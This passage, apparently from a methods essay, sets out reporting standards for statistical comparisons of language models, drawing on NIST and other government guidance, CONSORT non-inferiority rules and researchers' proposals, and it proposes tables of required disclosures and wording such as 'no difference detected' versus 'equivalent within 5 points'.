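The EU code leaves companies to work out what evidence "similarly safe or safer" requires, and most published comparisons follow no reporting rules. Arawjo's figure of 16%, or about 71 papers, comes from Bean and colleagues' *Measuring what Matters* (2025), which reviewed 445 benchmark papers and counted those that used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. The count includes these papers whether or not they used the statistics correctly, and it does not cover papers from 2026.

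### Government guidance

The US standards institute, NIST, released the first public draft of *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2) on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The accompanying notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary. Later that year, Arawjo cited the document, which was still a working draft, and wrote that NIST was asking testers for confidence intervals. The draft covers only automated benchmarks, so it doesn't apply to comparisons judged by people.

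In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3, 19 February 2026), NIST asks testers to say which kind of accuracy they mean. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because a claim about the wider population also has to allow for which questions happened to be in the benchmark.

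NIST also fitted a regression to the results of 22 models, giving each question its own difficulty. This produced narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but it requires more assumptions, which NIST wants testers to disclose. The report offers statistical methods, not a list of what to publish. NIST's newest draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for comments until 22 February 2027 and covers a different kind of study, which measures how much AI helps people carry out tasks.

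The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, gives more detailed advice in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It tells testers to choose the number of questions by power analysis, run each question several times, check model judges against human judgments and report uncertainty intervals. They should also record whether safeguards were on and keep full logs of the answers and verdicts. The Network recommends preregistration, in which testers agree on the experiments and a draft report before they start work with the model. The advice does not cover attack testing or the interpretation of results, so a tester could follow every step and still claim that two models perform equally because the difference between them was not significant.

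The Network suggests using 70–80% of the questions to tune prompts and settings and only 20–30% for the final test, which can make a comparison too small. On GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, that leaves about 50 for the final test. If the models disagree on a tenth of the questions, the minimum detectable difference rises from about 6 points with the full set to about 12. The Network calls these shares a rule of thumb and says that the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more. For a comparison, the tester should set the size of the final test first and tune on the rest.

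The Canadian AI Safety Institute sets out a minimum for public reports in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, on the website of Canada's innovation department (ISED). Testers should state the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the results and any conflicts of interest. If a model judged the answers, they should also give its version and instructions and say to what extent people checked its judgments. The guidance doesn't mention statistical power or equivalence margins.

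It also suggests comparing two models by checking whether their confidence intervals overlap, which can hide a clear difference. In its example, one model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly and another 87, and the intervals overlap. If the scores were instead 830 and 870 out of 1,000, the intervals (80.7% to 85.3% and 84.9% to 89.1%) would still overlap slightly. But if there were 100 questions that only one of the models answered correctly, the better model would have answered 70 of them and the other 30, a difference with a p-value below 0.001. Testers should report an interval for the difference between the models, not just one for each score.

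### Rules from medical trials

Medical journals have had rules for claims of "no worse" and "equal" since 2006, when Piaggio and colleagues extended CONSORT, the standard checklist for reporting randomized trials, to non-inferiority and equivalence trials. They updated the extension in 2012. Under it, researchers should identify the design in the title, state and justify the margin, say whether they used it to calculate the sample size, and interpret the result against it. None of the AI guidance above recommends stating a margin.

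Under the extension, a trial report should also state whether the patients and the standard treatment resemble those in the trials that first showed that treatment works. If the standard treatment has no effect under the new trial's conditions, a useless drug will look no worse than the standard one. Language model tests have the same weakness when the prompts are too easy or the judge too erratic to separate any two models. Testers can check for this by including a third, clearly weaker model. If the judge can't distinguish it from the other two, a finding of equivalence is weak evidence that those two perform equally well.

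Because CONSORT was written for trials of treatments, it has no items for prompts, model versions or model judges.

### Proposals from researchers

Singh proposes a five-line reporting standard: declare a margin, run a paired equivalence test at that margin, report the disagreement rate beside the difference in accuracy, compare the number of questions with the number required, and release per-question results. To show the effect, Singh reports the same comparison of GPTQ and AWQ twice. The usual version gives only two accuracies, 74.28% and 73.70%. Without a new experiment, the full version adds a 2-point margin, the disagreement rate, a 95% interval for the difference (−2.24 to +1.34 points), and the number of questions used beside the number required.

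Singh goes too far in concluding from the shortfall in questions that this evaluation can't support equivalence. The required number of questions is a planning figure for one pair of models, while this comparison pooled five pairs. Scaling the published interval down to 90% gives about −2.0 to +1.0 points, with the lower end right at the edge of the margin. Once the results are in, the claim should be based on the interval. Singh's standard also has no items for the choice of prompts or judges.

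Ayyagari asks anyone who ranks models with a model judge to run the judge at least five times, publish the flip rate with an interval, say which neighboring models in the ranking the data can't separate, and show results from more than one judge. For a comparison of two models, five full runs usually aren't worth doing, because in Ayyagari's data the choice of prompts limited precision more than the judge's inconsistency did. Judging 100 random pairs a second time is enough to distinguish a consistent judge from an erratic one. If five of the 100 verdicts changed, the 95% interval for the flip rate would be about 2% to 11%. Ayyagari's list omits a check of the judge's verdicts against human ones.

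A comparison should also report the share of verdicts its software failed to extract. In Ayyagari's early trials, that share was about 24% when Gemini gave its verdicts in free text. Silently dropping that many verdicts could favor either model.

Kotawala recommends reporting a resolution ratio, the number of questions in the test divided by the number needed to detect the observed gap with 80% power. He calls a gap unresolved if its ratio is below 1.

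In the running example, detecting a win rate of 53.8% would take about 1,395 votes, so the ratio is 80/1,395, or 0.06. A ratio this low is a useful warning against claiming that A leads. But the ratio can't support a claim of parity, because it shrinks as the observed gap shrinks. An exact tie gives a ratio of zero whether the test has 80 votes or 80,000. The minimum detectable difference, which Kotawala also calculates, does not have this problem.

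### A recommended standard

The standard below combines these rules and fills the gaps between them. The last column shows what even a small informal test should report.

| What to report | Reason | Small informal test |
|---|---|---|
| The exact claim and margin, fixed before collecting answers | A tester who has seen the result can choose a margin that fits it. None of the 16 sources that Singh audited had declared one. | Yes |
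| Where the prompts came from and how the tester chose them | The mix can decide the result. DeepSeek V4 Pro looked level with its rivals on one set of benchmarks and well behind on another. | Yes |
| Numbers of prompts, votes, ties, repeats and unreadable verdicts | Repeats are not new prompts. Microsoft's headline parity result rested on 181 distinct sentences. | Yes |
| An interval for the win rate or difference, and the minimum detectable difference | Readers can see which differences the data exclude and which the test would probably have missed. | Yes |
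| Model versions, dates, settings and agent software | Meta's arena score for Llama 4 came from a version it did not release. | Versions, and any settings that differed |
| The judge's identity, flip rate and agreement with people | A judge that leans towards one model can make a clear loser look level. | Who judged, and whether they were blind |
| Results before and after adjusting for style | On Compar:IA, the adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. | Raw result only |
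| Numbers of models and variants tried, and of early looks at the data | The best of 27 variants, all only as good as the rival, will win about 61% of its 80 votes on average. | Yes |
| The result for each prompt | Others can check the analysis, apply their own margin and reweight the prompts. | Keep the file |
| Who paid for the test and who ran it | Readers can judge whether they need an independent test. | Yes |

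The informal minimum takes a short paragraph and no extra votes. For the first item, a dated message to a colleague is enough.

If a comparison uses human labels to correct a model judge's verdicts, the interval must account for uncertainty from both the test prompts and the labeled sample. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for calculating such an interval. The labeled answers should come from the two models being compared, because Fiedler found that applying the same correction to both models could rank the worse one higher.

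A safety comparison should also report the following:

| What to report | Reason |
|---|---|
| Attempts per prompt | An attack that works 2% of the time has a 64% chance of succeeding within 50 independent tries. |
| Time, budget and skill spent attacking each model | Attacks developed against one model may miss the other's weaknesses. |
| An upper limit whenever the count of failures is zero | No failures in 100 trials is compatible with a failure rate of 3%. |
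| The grader's error rates for each model | OpenAI attributed most of an apparent gap between its models and Anthropic's to grader errors. |
| Refusals of harmless requests | A model that refuses everything has a perfect attack score. |
| Which safeguards were on | The tests of Kimi K3 compared capabilities, not the protection that the public products provide. |
| A non-inferiority test against a declared margin | Without one, a small test makes a more dangerous model look as safe as the old one. |

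Safety comparisons should test for non-inferiority by default, because wrongly trusting a dangerous model can deprive people of protections they need, which is worse than having to test a safe model further. An inconclusive test should therefore leave existing checks in place. For rare harms, the non-inferiority margin should be a ratio, such as "less than twice as often".

An informal safety test should at least report the number of attempts, the state of the safeguards and, for any count of zero, an upper limit on the true rate. ISED warns that a model judge can systematically misclassify refusals, so a person should also read a sample of the refusals.

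### Matching the words to the result

With a margin of 5 points, the wording follows from the interval. The examples assume 400 decisive votes on different prompts.

| Result for model B | Example | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| The 95% interval is entirely above 50% | 225 wins (51.4% to 61.1%) | "B is better than A" |
| The 90% interval is entirely between 45% and 55% | 200 wins (45.9% to 54.1%) | "B and A are equivalent within 5 points" |
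| The 90% interval is above 45% but extends past 55% | 210 wins (48.4% to 56.6%) | "B is no worse than A by more than 5 points" |
| The 90% interval extends below 45%, and the 95% interval includes 50% | 190 wins (90% interval, 43.4% to 51.6%) | "No difference detected" |

Of the four phrases, only "no difference detected" describes the test rather than the models. Reports should always give the interval and the minimum detectable difference with it, because readers may otherwise take it to mean "no difference".

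If B wins 1,920 of 4,000 votes, or 48%, the report should say both that B is significantly worse than A and that the two are equivalent within 5 points.

A tester who planned to show that B is no worse can also report that B is better if the 95% interval is entirely above 50%. If the plan was to show that B is better and the test failed to do so, the tester can claim "no worse" only if they set a margin beforehand.

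A report should use words such as "matches", "on par", "comparable" and "negligible" only if it states a margin. It should also name the population of questions that the claim covers. A claim about accuracy "on these 198 questions" concerns what NIST calls benchmark accuracy, while one about accuracy "on graduate-level science questions" concerns generalized accuracy and needs a wider interval.

### Rewriting "B matches A"

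In the running example, A won 43 of 80 prompts and B won 37, and the tester might announce that "B matches A". Suppose that the tester had declared a 5-point margin and that the test had the invented details below. Under the standard, the informal version could read:

> We detected no difference between A 2.1 and B 1.4. We wanted to know whether B is no worse than A by more than 5 points, and 80 prompts were too few to tell. We picked the prompts at random from October's help-desk requests and ran both models once, on default settings, on 3 November. For each prompt, one member of our support staff chose the better answer without knowing which model wrote it. They chose B 37 times and A 43 times, with no ties. B's win rate was 46% (95% interval 36% to 57%). The test had an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 34% or 66%, but would usually have missed a smaller difference. We tried no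 other models or variants and looked at the results once. Our company ran and paid for the test.

If the models are truly equal, the tester would need several hundred more votes to have a good chance of supporting the claim "no worse by more than 5 points" or "equivalent within 5 points".

The company can still choose B. If B costs half as much, an inconclusive test may be a good reason to try it, as long as nobody cites the test as proof that quality will stay the same.

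### Objections

Small organizations may object to the cost, and the Network leaves open which steps a tester with little money should put first. Such a tester could start with the informal column, since they already have nearly everything in it. More prompts and human labels do cost money, but a small test can meet the standard if it supports the claim being made. Ayyagari defends repeated judging as cheap compared with training the models, which is a fair argument to a developer but irrelevant to a company choosing between two suppliers.

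If testers publish their prompts, developers may train on them. ISED points out that developers can also use published questions to generate similar ones, so testers would have to withhold a large share to reduce the risk much. Some prompts, such as questions about making weapons, are dangerous in themselves.

Testers can provide most of the benefit of per-prompt data without releasing the text of the prompts. A file listing each prompt's ID number, its category and the two models' results lets anyone recompute the interval, the disagreement rate and the weights. It doesn't let them judge whether the prompts were fair, which was one of the complaints about CAISI's private PortBench. To address that, the tester can publish a few sample prompts and show the full set to an independent institute. NIST has started a program that tests models on data their developers have not seen, beginning with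 models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. In safety tests, the tester can publish the number of attempts and the attackers' budget while keeping the attacks private.

The objection about false precision is harder to answer, because an interval covers only the sources of error in its formula and can make a test with badly chosen prompts look rigorous. Reporting results from a second judge, a second wording of the prompts or a second set of weights alongside the original gives readers some idea of the errors that the interval leaves out. Rounding to whole points also helps, and reports of very small tests should give only the counts. Arawjo's software does not calculate any statistics for fewer than 15 items.

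Testers can also follow reporting rules without thinking. In medicine, researchers usually state a margin but often don't justify it, and a tester could likewise write "margin: 10 points" in every report. The standard should therefore require a sentence explaining why a difference of that size would not matter to the model's users, so that they can disagree.
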